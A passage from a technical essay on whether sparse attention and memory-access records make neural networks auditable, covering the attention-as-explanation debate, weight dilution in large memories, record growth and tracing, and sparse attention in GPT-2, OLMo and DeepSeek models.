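In the LSTM classifier, sparsemax weights identify the influential internal vectors almost perfectly. Part of this agreement is mathematically guaranteed if the classifier uses its internal vectors only through attention, because a vector with zero weight then has zero gradient, and removing it does not change the output. In the transformer, the weights agree well with the gradient measure but poorly with leave-one-out.

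The match with words is weaker than the match with internal vectors, except in the transformer's leave-one-out results, where both are poor. Sparsemax did not reliably improve the match with words, lowering the correlation in seven of the twelve comparisons and raising it in five. Meister and colleagues suggest that sparsity may make attention a worse explanation, because the correlation on IMDb fell as they made the weights sparser with sparsegen. Since the sparsemax results are mixed, that claim is weaker than the finding that sparsity doesn't reliably help.

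Another result from Meister and colleagues is unusable as it stands because their text contradicts their table. They measured the entropy of the words' importance, which is low when a few words have most of the influence, and correlated it with sparsegen's parameter $\lambda$, which makes attention sparser as it increases. They conclude that entropy rises with sparsity, but the correlations in the table are all negative, from −0.409 to −0.935, which would mean that influence became concentrated on fewer words. The contradiction is in both the preprint and the published conference version, and no correction seems to have appeared. Either the sign in the table or the sentence about it must be wrong, and the two possibilities have opposite implications for an auditor.

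They also repeated an experiment in which a classifier has to reach its original answers with attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. The LSTM's accuracy on IMDb fell from 90% to 76% when only the attention could change, but stayed at 90% when they trained a whole new network this way. The new network had presumably distributed the information differently among its internal vectors. Two memory networks could likewise be equally accurate but have very different access records, even if each record correctly described its own network.

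### The dispute over attention and its bearing on slots

Researchers still disagree about what such comparisons prove. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter argued in 2019 that a low correlation does not rule attention out as an explanation, because importance measures are not ground truth. Meister and colleagues accept this point, and the transformer results support it, since the two measures give very different correlations for the same internal vectors. In their preprint, Meister and colleagues also acknowledge a contrary finding by Marcos Treviso and André Martins (2020) that sparse attention was more useful for explaining a model's decisions. Treviso and Martins used a different measure of importance, so both results can be right. Saha and colleagues write that the value of attention as an explanation is still debated.

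Swapping a slot avoids some of this dispute, because the auditor predicts a particular new answer and doesn't need an independent ranking of importance. But a successful swap shows only that the answer depends on the slot, not which words shaped the slot's contents.

The difficulty that Meister and colleagues found plausibly applies to memory slots, because what a recurrent controller writes also carries information from earlier words. A writable memory can also mix information when several writes go to one slot or when a read influences what the controller writes next. However, they did not test a writable memory, and the problem should be smaller in some designs. A slot can be traced to one statement if the network encodes each statement separately, a feedforward controller writes it to an empty slot, and earlier reads don't affect the write.

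To test this directly, an auditor could use the journal to find the write that filled a slot, then measure how much the written vector changes when each earlier word changes. If one statement accounts for nearly all the change, the auditor can reasonably present it as the source of the slot's contents. If the influence is spread over the whole story, the auditor can use the record to identify the slot but not the words that determined its contents.

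## What happens with large memories and long runs

An auditor can run all of these tests by hand on a network with 20 slots and a few dozen steps. Larger networks and longer runs are harder to audit. A bigger memory has more slots that each access could use, a longer run adds accesses to the record, and extra heads or layers add accesses to every step. Sparse addressing helps a lot with a bigger memory, but much less with long runs and large numbers of heads.

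### More slots

Suppose one slot's score is 5 higher than all the others, which tie. In a memory of $N$ slots, its softmax weight is

$$w = \frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+N-1}$$

The weight on the best-matching slot falls from 0.70 with 64 slots to 0.00015 with a million, because the other 999,999 small exponentials add up to far more than the one large one. If that slot holds 10 and the others hold 0, the read falls from 7.0 to 0.0015. With a million slots, a record that drops weights below 0.01 would be empty, even though one slot clearly matched the key best.

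| Slots | Softmax weight | Lead that softmax needs for a weight of 0.5 | Weight with K = 4, rescaled | Sparsemax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.70 | 4.1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.9 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 13.8 | 0.98 | 1 |

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this dilution is unavoidable if the scores stay within a fixed range. Every weight then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of items $n$ grows. The paper also shows that the attention of a small model trained on sets of at most 16 items spread towards equal weights on larger sets.

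A controller can counter the dilution by raising the key strength, because the score lead that softmax needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of slots. But training a network with 64 slots does not require it to learn the key strength needed for a million.

Sparsemax needs a lead of only 1 to select a single slot, whatever the size of the memory. Vasylenko and colleagues prove a similar result for entmax when several slots are relevant. If $k$ slots tie for the top score, each gets a weight of $1/k$ and all the others get zero, provided that the lead is at least

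$$\frac{k^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha-1}$$

Four slots with equal scores take all the weight if they lead every other slot by at least 0.25 with sparsemax, or 1 with entmax at α = 1.5, regardless of memory size. With softmax, if the other slots are also tied, the four need a lead of 4.9 to get 90% of the weight in a memory of 64 slots, and 14.6 in a memory of a million.

A fixed lead over every wrong slot becomes harder for the right slot to achieve as the memory grows, because a larger memory contains more near matches. Suppose the key matches the right slot perfectly and every other slot holds a random vector of 32 numbers. The best-matching wrong slot then typically has a cosine similarity to the key of about 0.40 among 64 slots and 0.73 among a million. To give the right slot all the weight, sparsemax needs a key strength of about 1.7 in the small memory and 3.7 in the large one. Softmax needs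 about 4.4 and 19 to give it half the weight. In real memories, wrong slots can match the key more closely, because related facts may have similar vectors.

The fixed-K figures in the table assume that the network rescales the four weights it keeps. If it doesn't, the record still lists the right slot, but that slot contributes almost nothing because its softmax weight stays at 0.00015. The other three listed slots are chosen arbitrarily from 999,999 tied slots.

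Hard addressing avoids the dilution when the trained network is used, but not during training, because REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax both sample slots according to their softmax probabilities. In the memory of a million slots, they would sample the right slot about once in 6,700 attempts, even though its score is 5 higher than the others'.

### More steps

SAM's four heads add 16 reads to the record at every step. The table shows how the record grows over 4,000 steps and over 200,000. Rae and colleagues reached about 4,000 steps in training with two million slots, and their longest test ran for 200,000.

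| Addressing, with four heads | Entries per step | Over 4,000 steps | Over 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 4 | 16,000 | 800,000 |
| Fixed number, K = 4 | 16 | 64,000 | 3.2 million |
| Dense, two million slots | 8 million | 32 billion | 1.6 trillion |

These are reads only. Each head can also write to five slots per step, which adds up to 4 million entries over the longest run.

The sparse record is easy to store. At 16 bytes per entry, the 3.2 million reads from the 200,000-step run take up about 51 megabytes. But a person checking one entry per second would need 111 eight-hour days to read them all, and 18 hours even for the 4,000-step run. Each entry is as easy to read as in a short run, but nobody can read enough of them to notice a pattern.

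### Searching and tracing the record

An auditor can load a long record into a database and search it instead of reading it. They can then quickly find every step that wrote to slot 7, every slot that the network wrote to but never read, or every slot that it read just before a wrong answer. However, they will find only what they thought to look for.

Provenance tracing starts from an answer and lists the slots that the network read to produce it. It then finds the writes that filled those slots, the reads that fed the controller just before each write, and so on back to the input. With hard addressing, one head and full erasure, this produces a single chain. With four heads that read four slots each, every stage can multiply the number of slots by 16, so the fourth stage can contain 65,536 slots even if each slot holds only one write. Repeated slots will reduce this number, but the trace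 can still soon cover much of the run.

The auditor could follow only the strongest links, but this brings back the problem with trimmed records. If the auditor drops 10% of the weight at each link, a chain of five links accounts for only 59% of the original influence.

SAM's write rule makes long histories harder to trace in another way. SAM can keep adding to a slot that the network reads constantly, and it never clears that slot. After 10,000 reads, the slot can contain parts of 10,000 writes, so the contents of the most-used slots are the hardest to attribute.

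A larger memory does let SAM run longer without overwriting facts to make space. If each of the four heads clears one slot per step, a run of 200,000 steps clears at most 800,000 slots, so two million slots are more than enough.

A trace that follows only slots also omits information that a recurrent controller carries in its state. If the auditor adds that state to the trace, every write depends on every earlier step, so the trace includes the whole run. A feedforward controller avoids both problems.

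Tracing also identifies only possible influences, so the auditor still has to change slots and rerun the network to find out which reads mattered. If each rerun takes a minute, testing all 3.2 million reads one at a time would take about six years. Testing a random sample is more practical. If the auditor tests 300 reads and none has a given fault, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all reads have it, though that could still be nearly 32,000 reads.

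How well any of this works on a large memory is still unknown. The study that decoded an NTM's contents used a memory with only 20 slots, and the experiments on SAM, the D-NTM and TARDIS did not include an audit of a large memory.

### More heads and layers

The best evidence about large numbers of heads and layers comes from transformers. At each layer, a transformer stores an entry for every token, and each head reads from the entries of the current and earlier tokens. Transformers never overwrite entries, so results from them apply to reading from a large memory, but not to choosing where to write or to tracing a slot that several writes have changed.

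*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, which first appeared in December 2025 and has since been revised, takes language models that already work and trains them further to use fewer connections. A connection is one head's read of one token's entry while processing another token. The method adds a gate to each connection:

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad P(A_{ij}=1)=\sigma(q_i^{\top}k_j)$$

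Here $w_{ij}$ is the ordinary softmax weight, $v_j$ is the stored value, and the gate $A_{ij}$ is either 0 or 1. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the match between the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ into the probability that the gate is open. Gumbel-softmax with a straight-through gradient makes the gates trainable.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss at or below a target. The program automatically increases the pressure on gates to close when the loss is below the target and eases it when the loss is above, so there is no need to choose a fixed number of connections in advance.

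| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training sequences | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their target loss. The paper's claim that they retain their original loss is slightly overstated, because the targets correspond to a perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) about 2% higher than the original for GPT-2 and 4% higher for OLMo.

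The record of open gates has the same small leak as the record from a fixed K without rescaling. The softmax runs over all the tokens before the gates are applied, so the score of a connection with a closed gate still affects the weights of the open connections.

### How much smaller the circuits become

The researchers then measured how many components each model needs for a task. In one task, the model has to continue a sentence about an event that lasted from the year 1363 to 13–, so the next two digits should be above 63. The researchers also prepared a corrupted prompt with 1301 as the starting year. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on the corrupted prompt, and ranked the heads by how much this changed the model's preference for a correct answer. They then kept only the top-ranked heads and counted how many they needed to preserve 90% of that preference.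 They ranked individual connections in the same way.

On a task of copying a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Because the number of heads fell much less than the number of connections, an auditor who inspects whole heads will benefit less than one who inspects connections.

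A second analysis traced how one internal feature of GPT-2 influences another. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens within heads and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the influence. The researchers could skip every closed connection, which cut the time to calculate attributions for a prompt from several hours to several minutes.

These smaller circuits describe the sparse model, not the original. On two GPT-2 tasks, the most important heads in the two models overlapped by only about 40–50%. Single connections overlapped by about 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. An auditor therefore can't inspect a sparse copy of a model and assume that the original works the same way, so the organisation has to use the sparse model itself for the audit to apply.

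Even a tiny share of connections can be a large number. OLMo-7B has 1,024 heads across its layers. If each token can read itself and all earlier tokens, a 512-token text has about 131,000 possible connections per head. Keeping 0.44% of them leaves about 590,000 across all heads. The whole record is still long, and the small circuits make tasks easier to analyse because the researchers searched for the connections that mattered to one answer.

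The evidence on longer texts is preliminary. The researchers trained dense and sparse versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on contexts of 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its connections. It found a fact hidden in a long text with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the dense version, and retrieved a hidden passkey with 92.2% accuracy, compared with 92.5%. This suggests that sparse reading can work over thousands of tokens, but the researchers call interpreting models with contexts of 64,000 tokens or more an open challenge.

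*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that attention-sparse training makes attention patterns easier to interpret with little loss of performance, and that many of the removed connections may have been redundant noise. It lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation. It also warns that current interpretable-by-design methods don't make a model's computation completely or immediately understandable. The assessment is not fully independent, because Florent Draye co-authored the survey and is a first author of the sparse post-training study.

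The survey also gives reasons not to treat a small circuit as a full explanation of a behaviour. It reports that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, partly because models have redundant pathways. It also describes an earlier attempt to make neurons easier to interpret by suppressing all but the strongest. The suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of features, and a later layer could amplify them again. Sparse attention might similarly push the mixing of information into other parts of the network. Making the network's parameters sparse too is a possible response, but according to the survey, this requires much more computation, and keeping the network interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains challenging.

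### Sparse attention in deployed language models

DeepSeek uses sparse attention in its deployed large language models to reduce the computation needed for long texts, not to help auditors. These models are still a much larger test of whether a network can work with a limited number of reads.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model that adds a small scoring network, called an indexer, to each attention layer. For each new token, the indexer scores the entries for all earlier tokens and selects 2,048. The main attention then applies softmax to only those entries, so unselected entries add nothing to the read and don't affect its weights. With 128,000 earlier tokens, each layer reads about 1.6% of the entries. All the heads in a layer share the same selection, so each layer produces one list per token instead of one per head.

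DeepSeek converted an existing dense model in two stages. It first trained only the indexer to imitate the dense attention, using 2.1 billion tokens, then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. In the second stage, the indexer still learned by imitation instead of from the model's prediction errors, which avoids passing gradients through the selection.

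According to DeepSeek, the sparse model performed about as well as its dense predecessor on short and long texts. On an independent test of reasoning over long documents, it scored four points higher. This is good evidence that a large model can be limited to a fixed number of reads without harming its performance. The sparse post-training study reports that imposing such a limit after training badly damages a model's performance, which is consistent with DeepSeek's decision to train its model extensively with the limit in place.

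The resulting record is still much too long to read. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that every layer selects its own entries, so the model reads 2,048 entries per layer for each token. The record also only partly answers an auditor's question, because softmax gives every selected entry some weight.

Later models have shorter lists of less precise entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layers. One merges neighbouring tokens into compressed entries and selects a fixed number of them to read. The other merges much longer stretches of text and reads every resulting entry. Both also read a small window of recent tokens.

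The technical summary *DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that the model selects 1,024 entries after compression by a factor of 4. Each entry blends information from up to eight tokens because the compressed stretches of text overlap. An auditor can therefore trace an entry to a short passage, but not to a single word. In the layers with heavier compression, one entry covers 128 tokens.

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each, while 20 layers read everything at a compression of 128 to 1. With a context of one million tokens, the first group reads 10,752 entries for each new token and the second reads about 156,000, for a total of about 167,000, not counting the recent tokens. A record of these reads for a 500-token answer would therefore contain more than 80 million entries. The number of reads in the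 layers that select entries is the same for any long text, but the number in the other layers grows with the text's length.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that drops the layers that read everything, so all its attention outside the local windows uses selected entries. DeepSeek trained this sparse attention from scratch on sequences of 64,000 tokens, with no initial dense stage. In the D-NTM experiments, by contrast, the feedforward network with hard addressing did much better when training started dense. The two cases differ in many ways, and DeepSeek's model reads many entries at a time and doesn't have to learn where to write. Still, its training shows that sparse reading does not always require a dense stage at the start.

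Some layers in this model reuse the list that an earlier layer selected, so an auditor has fewer distinct lists to examine. In the second half of the network, later indexers can also be limited to a pool of candidates that an earlier indexer chose. If the relevant entry is missing from the pool, those layers can't select it. A record for such a model should include the pool as well as the final lists, so that the auditor can tell at which stage the model lost the entry.

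Other shortcuts create the same need. *HiSparse* (2026) compares methods that select individual tokens with methods that select whole blocks or pages of text, which give a coarser record. *AttentionIndex* (2026) measures a fast selection method by its recall, the share of entries found by a full search that the fast method also finds. It would be useful to measure recall in any future test of a large memory with approximate search.
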